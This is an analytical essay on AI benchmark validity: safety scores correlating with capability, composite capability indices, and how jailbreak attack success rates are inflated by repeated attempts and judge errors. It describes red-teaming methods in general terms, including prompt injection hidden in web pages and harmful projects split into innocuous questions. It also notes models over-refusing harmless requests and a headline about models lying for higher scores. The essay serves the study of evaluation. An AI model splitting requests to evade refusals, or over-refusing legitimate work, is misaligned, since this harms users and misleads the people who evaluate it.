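| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

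For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with each other on average. Setting that average against a correlation with the combined score is slightly unfair, because a combined score contains less noise than a single benchmark. The combined score captured 70.8% of the variation, which implies that a typical capability benchmark correlates about 0.84 with it (the square root of 0.708). ETHICS, at 0.82, still looks much like another capability benchmark. Assuming that two measures differ because they have different names is known in psychology as the jangle fallacy.

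The negative correlation for jailbreaks is less certain. With 26 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.31 would run from about −0.63 to 0.08, so resistance to these attacks may be unrelated to capability.

The choice of formula can also make a safety score depend on capability. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose model A is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while model B is always certain and right 90% of the time. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, but B has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.24, because the score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores correlated 0.96 with their accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated only 0.20.

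"Safetywashing" (Ren et al., 2024) concludes that around half of safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability, and it recommends that builders publish the correlation for every new one. A score can be accurate despite a high correlation. More capable models may really be less prone to misconceptions, in which case their TruthfulQA scores should be higher. But a higher score on a highly correlated benchmark doesn't show that the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable.

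Desai and colleagues confirmed part of this with twice as many models. Their benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but the average difference was only 0.04. They also showed that low correlation with capability isn't enough to validate a safety benchmark, because many bias and refusal benchmarks agree poorly with others that have the same label.

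*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found that the correlation between safety scores and capability depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on safe and unsafe cases, had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Specificity, the share of safe cases that a model correctly labels safe, had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.32 with MMLU.

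The audit also shows the danger of using few models. Specificity on one benchmark and safety on another correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The first result was not strong evidence, because its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.94 to 0.22.

### What weak agreement can mean

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement between safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. Some concepts have several parts that need not be correlated. Doctors use the Apgar score to summarise a newborn's condition from five signs, such as pulse and breathing, and the score can be useful even if the signs are only loosely related. Bias may be similar. A model could treat applicants for a scholarship equally but still rely on stereotypes when answering questions about strangers.

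This defence supports the individual benchmarks but undermines the broad label they share. If bias has several unrelated parts, a company that tests one of them can't claim that its model is less biased in general. It has to name the part it tested, as the Apgar score does by listing its five signs.

Another limitation is that Desai and colleagues had to assign the labels themselves, because benchmark papers are often vague about what they measure. Some of their choices affect the results. They followed HELM in classing TruthfulQA as a knowledge benchmark, while Ren and colleagues counted it as a safety benchmark. Desai and colleagues also put sycophancy in the same "unsafe behaviour" group as WMDP, a quiz on hazardous science. WMDP is meant to measure a kind of knowledge, so its builders would expect it to be strongly related to capability.

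### The case for publishing item-level results

Researchers can find many of these problems only if they have each model's answer to each question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions in Desai and colleagues' sample. The scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a reader who sees only the total score might conclude that the model lacks knowledge it may have declined to share.

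Two benchmarks can also rank models similarly by total score even when the underlying answers suggest different abilities. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, rank models fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.57. But fitting a separate ability for each benchmark, rather than one shared ability, improved AUC by 0.063, about five times the average gain for capability benchmarks with the same label. Someone with only the rankings might have concluded that CALM measures reasoning.

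*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish questions, test conditions, responses and scores in a common format whenever law and ethics allow. Its authors have started an archive, OpenEval, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Desai and colleagues have also released their data, which took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips to collect. With these data, someone building a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and check, with little computing, whether it agrees with the benchmarks it should agree with.

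The main objection to the proposal is that published questions end up in training data and make later scores meaningless. The proposal describes this risk as manageable, and evaluators could avoid most of it by publishing only a table of which questions each model got right, with the questions numbered but not shown. The comparison of shared and separate abilities requires only that table. The table would also have exposed the 52 faulty bAbI questions, since almost every model failed all of them, but someone with access to the text would still have had to find out why.

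## Composite capability indices

A composite index weights and combines several measures into one number. If capability benchmarks rank models similarly even when they are labelled as testing different abilities, one number might summarise many benchmarks with little loss of information. Two prominent indices for AI models are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of chosen tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates a single underlying ability from whatever scores are available.

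### Weights that somebody chooses

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its benchmarks itself and chooses the weight each one gets in its composite index. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a July 2026 copy of the company's leaderboard and notes that the scores are comparable because every model is tested with the same harness. But no procedure can make the weights correct, and changing them can change which model ranks first.

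| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Model Y | 70 | 70 | 65 | 68.3 | 68.75 |

Y leads when the three tests are weighted equally, but X leads when the first test counts double. If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, X leads whenever the first test's weight exceeds about 38%, and the scores don't show whether the weight should be that high.

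Total factor productivity also needs weights, but those come from cost shares, which under Solow's assumptions reflect what each input adds to output. The weight on a coding test has no such meaning. A company could give its weights such a meaning by basing each one on the value of the matching work it assigns to AI, but the index would suit only that company.

### Weights that come out of a statistical model

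The ECI uses item response theory, like METR's time horizon, but treats a whole benchmark as a single test item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The formula is the Rasch model with an added slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power.

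Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody sets weights in this model, but the formulas imply them. A benchmark's influence on a model's ECI is roughly proportional to:

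α² × p(1 − p) ÷ σ²

Here p is the model's expected score and σ is the amount of noise in the benchmark's results. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally noisy, ARC-AGI counts about 7 times as much as WeirdML for a model with an ECI near 145. For a model at 165, which should score 98% on ARC-AGI, WeirdML counts about 1.3 times as much as ARC-AGI. The weights therefore shift towards the tests that can still distinguish models at a given level.

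The weights reflect how well each benchmark's results agree with the others', which may have little to do with how much people need the skill it tests. A benchmark for a valuable skill unrelated to the others would look noisy and have a shallow slope, so it would get little weight. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

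A composite index also still depends on which benchmarks people choose to include. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the questions and answers were the same. If benchmark builders publish five mathematics benchmarks for every one on office work, an index that includes them all will give more weight to mathematics.

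### Missing scores

Few models are tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The ECI can be calculated without them, as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark to link the benchmarks together. Suppose an old model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and a new model only on a hard one. If several other models have been tested on both, their scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, and the old and new models can be placed on the same scale.

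Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes give little information about how capable it is. A very strong model might therefore not get an ECI until there are harder tests. Developers may also publish only their best results, a bias that Epoch AI reduces by running some benchmarks itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

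A weighted average needs a rule for missing scores as well as a set of weights. Zhu reports average Intelligence Index values for two groups that together contain 409 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. But only 117 configurations on the whole leaderboard had a score on GDPval, a test of paid professional tasks. An index that covers all 409 has to either leave out such tests or account for the missing scores.

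The rule for handling missing scores can matter as much as the weights. If model X had never taken the third test and the index averaged the other two, X would score 75 instead of 66.7 and overtake Y. Estimating the missing score from similar models would be fairer, but it would assume X has no unusual weakness on that test.

### Revisions

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on another, although the model hadn't become less capable. New versions of an index can change the tests, the weights or both, and a small change is enough to produce a gap of that size. If a test with a weight of 10% on which a model scored 95 is replaced by one on which it scores 15, the model's index falls by 8 points. Two models' scores are comparable only on the same version, and tracking a trend across versions requires some models with scores on both.

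The ECI changes more gradually. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model as data arrive, so an AI model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. To keep the scale steady, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

The ECI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a correction to the underlying estimate for either one changes other models' scores. For example, if the underlying estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and a newer model are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, the newer model has an ECI of 170. If new data then raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.2, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the newer model drops to about 163, although its own results have not changed.

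A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post on LessWrong, wanted more evidence that the index would still work once models saturate the current benchmarks. The reader suggested extending it back to models from before 2023 and the benchmarks used to evaluate them. This would be a good test, because an index that can't link past generations of benchmarks probably won't link future ones either.

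### Factor analysis and the general factor

The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Factor analysis offers a way to examine that assumption. It explains the correlations between tests by a small number of unobserved variables, called factors. With one factor, a model's standardised score on test *i* is:

score on test i = λᵢ × factor + error

The loading, λᵢ, is the correlation between the test and the factor. The error covers everything specific to the test, such as its answer format. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should therefore have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

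Researchers see only the correlations and work backwards to the loadings. Here, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 is 0.81, the square of the first loading. With more than three tests, researchers can also check whether one factor can reproduce all the correlations.

Each squared loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. In this example, the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%. Common variance is the part of the total variance that the tests share through factors. If there are several factors, researchers often report how much of the common variance the largest one explains.

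The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor underlies performance on all of them. Scores on AI benchmarks are correlated in the same way, often more strongly. But a general factor summarizes these correlations without identifying their cause. Scores could rise together because models have one general ability, or because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time.

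### Shared causes and defined concepts

Low correlations between an index's parts are a problem if the index is reflective, but not if it is formative. In a reflective index, the parts share a cause, like the readings of several thermometers in one room. If the thermometers disagree, some of them must be wrong. In a formative index, the parts define the concept. Household wealth, for example, is the sum of savings, home value and pension, and the total is correct even if households with large pensions don't tend to have expensive homes.

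For a reflective index with *k* equally good parts and an average correlation of *r* between them, the share of variation in the average that comes from the common cause is:

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks. With that correlation, 98% of the variation in an index of the benchmarks would reflect what the index was meant to measure. With an average correlation of 0.10, the share would be 57%. This calculation is irrelevant to household wealth.

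An average of eleven thermometers is almost as good as an average of twelve, but leaving the home out of a measure of wealth changes what is being measured.

The ECI is reflective, since its formula treats every score as the result of a single capability, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. The Artificial Analysis index makes more sense as a formative index, a summary of performance on a stated mix of tasks. The tests in a formative index don't have to correlate, but the choice of mix has to be justified. The name "Intelligence Index" encourages readers to treat it as reflective. When the tests are highly correlated, the weights matter less for ranking models with very different scores, but they can still change the order of models with similar scores, as happened with X and Y.

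### Separating model size from ability

Model size, meaning the number of parameters, may be a common cause of high scores across tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from model size and correlated the prediction errors, and the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for some of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it.

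An ordinary factor analysis of the same data found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size. In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which influence the scores. The model also puts scores on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. With this model, no single factor dominates, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance.

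The fall from 72% to 41% came from the change to a log-odds scale, which broke up the dominant factor, and not from separating size from ability. In Kearns's comparison, a version with the log-odds scale but no size term gave almost the same shares as the full model (41%, 37% and 14%). The full model predicted 12 of 19 held-out tasks better than an existing method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant.

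If larger models really are more capable, controlling for size removes real ability from the scores, much as controlling for years of schooling would remove real knowledge from history test scores. The adjusted scores help developers see which training methods get the most from a given size, but someone choosing a model to use needs to know its full ability, including the part due to size.

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) also treat size and ability as separate, but they score each model on several skills. A model's score on a skill depends on the model's family, such as Llama 3, and on features such as its size and the amount of training data. On 12 benchmarks, they found that a separate pattern for each skill described the effect of scale better than one overall law. Their method requires each model's size and amount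 of training data, which developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't publish.

### Zhu's two tests

Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, measure anything that a general index doesn't. The study covers 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, but the main tests use only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12. Zhu used release date instead of size because dates are public, and fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

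In the first test, Zhu compared the strength of each possible factor with what random numbers would produce. Only one factor exceeded its chance threshold, with a strength of 9.53 against 1.79. The second reached 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

The study's headline result is that the first factor accounts for 74.5% of common variance. A single factor would account for 100% by definition, so Zhu calculated the share from a version of the analysis with three factors, even though the test supported only one. In that version, the economic benchmarks grouped together after an adjustment for release date, but Zhu treats this result as exploratory.

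Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting every score for date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is unclear how much of the general factor comes from newer models being better at everything. Zhu suggests that buyers compare models released at about the same time.

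In the second test, Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. The gain was small but statistically significant overall and for three of the four benchmarks individually.

The structural test supports a single dimension, but the predictive test shows that one number misses some useful information. These results are compatible because a second factor has to be strong to stand out from chance in a sample of 96, while even a little extra information can improve a prediction.

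The predictive result depends on the method. It holds for ridge regression and elastic net, linear methods that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. With random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, the single average did better on all four economic benchmarks. These tree-based methods were less accurate overall, and 96 configurations may be too few for them to make good use of three inputs. The linear results therefore deserve more weight, but the result still needs to be repeated on new data because it reverses with the method.

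Several factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, and by a slightly larger margin, so even the favourable result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. Zhu hid the economic benchmarks one at a time, which left the other three among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would better test whether academic benchmarks are enough to predict performance on work-like tasks, but Zhu didn't do this.

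### The case for one index

A composite covers more skills than any single benchmark, and errors specific to one test partly cancel out. Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. This is convergent evidence for the scale, although both measures lean towards tasks that can be scored automatically.

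An index that links old tests to new ones can also track progress for longer than a single benchmark can. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer distinguish the best models. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability, measured on their scale, grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards.

They also tested their method for detecting such changes on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. But when the rate had not changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of five and the method caught all of them, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38)), so an alarm is a good reason to look for other evidence.

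A change in the speed of progress also means little without equal units, which Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the ECI is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that modelling assumptions dictate these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is correct about the formula, because one could stretch the top of the scale and adjust the curve to match without changing any predicted score. The spacing between models therefore depends on the choice of curve, although the data largely determine their order. Lewis adds that a shared measurement fault may explain why the 2024 acceleration appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizon, since people design benchmarks around the models available at the time.

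### What no component tests

Every index gives zero weight to whatever its tests leave out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs ignores speed and price and probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The ECI also excludes benchmarks that rate models by head-to-head comparisons, including some in which people choose the answer they prefer, because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1. Better statistics can't fill these gaps. If no component tests whether an agent asks before it deletes a file, two agents that differ only in this respect will get the same index score.

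An index also hides differences between models that are visible in its component scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. A buyer who needs software written and one who needs photographs analysed might reasonably choose different models, even if both models have the same ECI.

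Such differences can be large even when an index predicts well on average. In Zhu's study, the simple average was typically off by almost half a standard deviation on the economic benchmarks, and the error was much larger for some models. On GDPval, one version of Grok 4.3 scored more than one standard deviation above the prediction from the other benchmarks, even with three factors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that fell furthest below their predictions. Artificial Analysis publishes the component scores next to its index, so a buyer can look up the test closest to the intended work or apply different weights.

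## Attack success and refusal rates

Most tests in a capability index have an answer key, but most safety tests don't, so a judge has to decide whether each reply was harmful. The usual headline number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which the judge decided that the system produced the unwanted behaviour. ASR comes from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

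A goal is a harmful request in its plain form. Testers may send it unaltered, disguise it or spread it over several messages. A person can judge the replies, but this is slow and expensive. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe three kinds of automated judge: a program that searches the reply for set phrases, a small model trained to classify replies, and a large language model given instructions for judging them.

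People use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates often don't support such claims.

### What an attack success rate estimates

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading because the metric usually counts goals met, not successful attacks. Suppose testers try three attacks for each of four goals, and one attack succeeds for each of two goals. The ASR would usually be reported as 50%, although only 2 of the 12 attacks succeeded.

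| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | success | success | failure |
| Goal 2 | success | failure | failure |
| Goal 3 | failure | failure | success |
| Goal 4 | failure | failure | failure |

Four of the 12 attempts succeeded (33%). The best single attack, A, met two of the four goals (50%), and three of the four goals were met by at least one attack (75%). All three figures are correct, and researchers have published both the second and the third kind as "Top-1" ASR.

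Each figure has a different estimand, the true quantity that a reported number estimates. For an attack success rate (ASR), the estimand is a probability of success that depends on what counts as success, which goals matter, and what the attacker can do, including the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two ASRs can be compared if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. Similarly, a new drug isn't shown to be better if its two-year survival rate is higher than the old drug's three-year rate, however large the trial.

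A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of goals against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, while an established attack succeeded on 31%. The new attack collected 8 replies at each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The established attack got one reply per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the two rates are little help in deciding which attack is better.

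Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies at every setting. The single-try rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of goals met at least once rose steadily as the settings became more random. This can happen because, as with benchmark tasks, repeated tries help more when many goals each have some chance of success than when a few goals account for most of the successes.

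They also sent unaltered requests 50 times each to a smaller Llama 2 model, with very random sampling, and met 83% of the goals. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method scored 88% on that model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeated tries explain much of the success that sophisticated attacks seemed to have.

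### Errors by the judge

Even with matching estimands, the judge can make two systems look different. Three quantities determine by how much:

- α is the true probability that an attack succeeds.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.

A counted success is either a real one that the judge recognised, which happens with probability TPR · α, or a failure that the judge got wrong, which happens with probability FPR · (1 − α). Adding the two gives:

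expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The sum is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 for A and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for B. B appears much less safe only because the judge's errors tend to be false "successes" on B's replies and false "failures" on A's. Reporting a judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

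One group of researchers found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of replying safely that their judges often mistook for compliance. In their results for two later models, the ranking reversed when the judge changed. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

If evaluators know the judge's error rates for each system, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

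α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.50 for both A and B. But it requires people to label a sample of each system's replies, and it becomes useless as TPR approaches FPR, because the judge's verdict then hardly depends on whether the attack succeeded.

False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare, as they should be for a well-defended system. If the true attack success rate is 2% and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the expected measured success rate is 6.7%, and only 27% of the replies the judge flags are harmful.

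*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a similar proportion in practice. People checked 6,642 replies from four open models that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the paper's counts imply that they agreed with the judge on only 22%. (The percentages printed beside the counts are reversed, but the paper's statement that replies became rarer as their harm rating rose supports the counts.) The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where average accuracy was only a little over 50%. When the two groups are equal in size, TPR − FPR equals twice the accuracy minus one. With a judge that is 55% accurate, the measured ASR would therefore rise by only 10 points if the true rate rose from 0% to 100%.

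That is close to a worst case, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the study as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. The judges would do better on all of a model's replies. Still, the flagged replies are the ones an ASR counts as successful attacks, and using several judges didn't solve the problem because they tended to make the same mistakes.

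Making more attempts per goal increases the chance that a false positive will be counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, a model that never complied would still appear broken on 98% of goals after 392 attempts at each. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported attack success rate (ASR), which drew up to 10,000 replies per goal, had the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. This correction did not account for successes the judge had missed, because nobody had labelled the unflagged replies.

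### Harmful requests that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can be misleading if the requests in the test aren't harmful. The comparison of 17 attacks used 160 requests in 16 categories based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded on the first try with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues thought it more likely that many of the requests were acceptable than that the models were very unsafe. One request in the adult content category, for example, was for tips on using adult dating apps.

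They checked the ten requests in the political category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without naming a campaign. In one case Llama 3 replied that it could help and asked for details, which is hard to call a violation. It refused the one request where complying would clearly have broken the policy.

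The original comparison reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. But between one and eight of the ten requests tested that ban, depending on how one reads the borderline cases, so the rate is weak evidence of how well the models upheld it. Chouldechova and colleagues published a full check of only this category, so the other 15 could be better or worse.

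The same weakness affects comparisons between categories. A model may have a higher attack success rate for adult content than for crime just because the test's requests about adult content are milder. Drawing requests from real use in each category would fix this, but the result would describe typical use rather than the model's vulnerability to a determined attacker.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

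Most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, which leaves no place for the many replies that neither refuse nor fully comply. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated replies on a five-point scale, from explicit refusal (1) to full compliance (5). Replies in between seemed to engage but avoided helping (2), gave some relevant information with caveats (3), or mostly complied while expressing doubt (4). The researchers counted ratings of 3 and above as harmful. With a threshold of 4, replies rated 3 would have counted as safe, and the attack success rate would have been lower.

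The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if it complied with the request but gave instructions that wouldn't have worked. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model will comply, but it overstates the danger from a model that complies incompetently.

Refusal rates also miss harm that builds up over several answers. Purpura and colleagues describe attacks that start with innocent questions and escalate. Each answer can look acceptable to a judge who reads only that answer. Someone could also divide a harmful project into ten ordinary questions, and a model that refuses 99% of openly harmful requests might answer all ten. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than its predecessor in scenarios where the harm "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5's answers in long conversations were sometimes more detailed than they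 should have been, a fault that refusal rates wouldn't show.

Attack success rate can also penalise good behaviour. Suppose someone asks how much of an illegal drug to take, and the model explains the signs of an overdose and where to get help. A judge that looks only for a refusal would count the attack as successful.

An ASR also leaves out harmless requests that the model refuses. As the negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal scores suggested, a model can often improve one at the expense of the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models tested as agents, it helped most often with legitimate security work and refused malicious requests least often. Refusal rates alone would make Sonnet 5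 look like an improvement and Opus 5.5 like a failure, though each may differ from the models it was compared with mainly in its threshold for refusing. A developer can also change that threshold after testing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tries to deal with this through a safety index that averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted double, a model that refused everything would score 67, while one that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 92. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids most disputes about borderline requests but means that a high score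 is no evidence about bias or manipulation.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, and open models on its own computers without safety filters. It aims to imitate what a motivated person could do, since anyone can download an open model and run it unfiltered. The comparison is fair for a policymaker who wants to know what such a person could obtain. But it can't show which developer trained its model better, because filters may affect the proprietary models' scores and not the open models'.

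### What developers disclose about their own rates

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish with new models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually informative about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. According to VentureBeat, the card breaks down the attack success rate by product, number of attempts and safeguards.

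| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | No | 0% |
| Computer use | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Computer use | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Computer use | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

Anthropic could truthfully have advertised any of these figures as the model's ASR. Together, they also show that some computer-use scenarios must be far harder to attack than others, which no single figure shows. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the ASR would have passed 78.6% within eight attempts. Reaching that rate took about 200 attempts, and no attack succeeded in about a fifth of the scenarios.

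Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, and it states which version each test used. It reports results for single requests and longer conversations separately. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, did about as well as its predecessor in conversations, and improved in both when given the safety instructions Anthropic uses on its website. A business that builds on the model without those instructions should therefore expect worse results than a visitor to the site gets. Most of the card's figures for other developers' models come from those developers' publications or public leaderboards, so its comparisons may combine different protocols.

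*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card for its October models, has separate sections for jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection and "safe completions", which credits safe answers as well as refusals. OpenAI's announcements can be less specific. OpenAI wrote that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests "on our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every non-refusal counted as a successful attack, the ASRs would be 8.5% and 41%. OpenAI attributes the gain to the model's training, but it also runs separate classifiers and monitors accounts, so 8.5% probably isn't the share of attacks that would get through the finished product.

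Test conditions can get lost in news coverage even when the tester discloses them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, labels its rates for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt. Its prompt-injection rates use more attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives one Nvidia model's rate as 94.3% "across 15 different attacks", while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the 94.3% without the number of attacks. If the figure means at least one success in 15 independent attempts, the average single attempt could succeed as little as 17% of the time. That is still a poor result, but a reader who sees only the 94.3% could easily compare it with the tracker's single-attempt rates.

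### Uses that survive these objections

When the purpose of red teaming is to discover weaknesses, one real success is enough to show that a weakness exists, and engineers can start fixing it without knowing what share of attacks would have worked. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this kind of testing from their criticism.

A developer can also defend an imperfect ASR as a way to track its own models with a fixed protocol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the ASR on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, with 15 attempts each time. The formula for judge error supports this use up to a point. If TPR and FPR stay the same, then:

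change in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × change in α

Given the judge's error rates for system B, a 10-point fall in the true rate would appear as a 6-point fall, which is in the right direction but too small.

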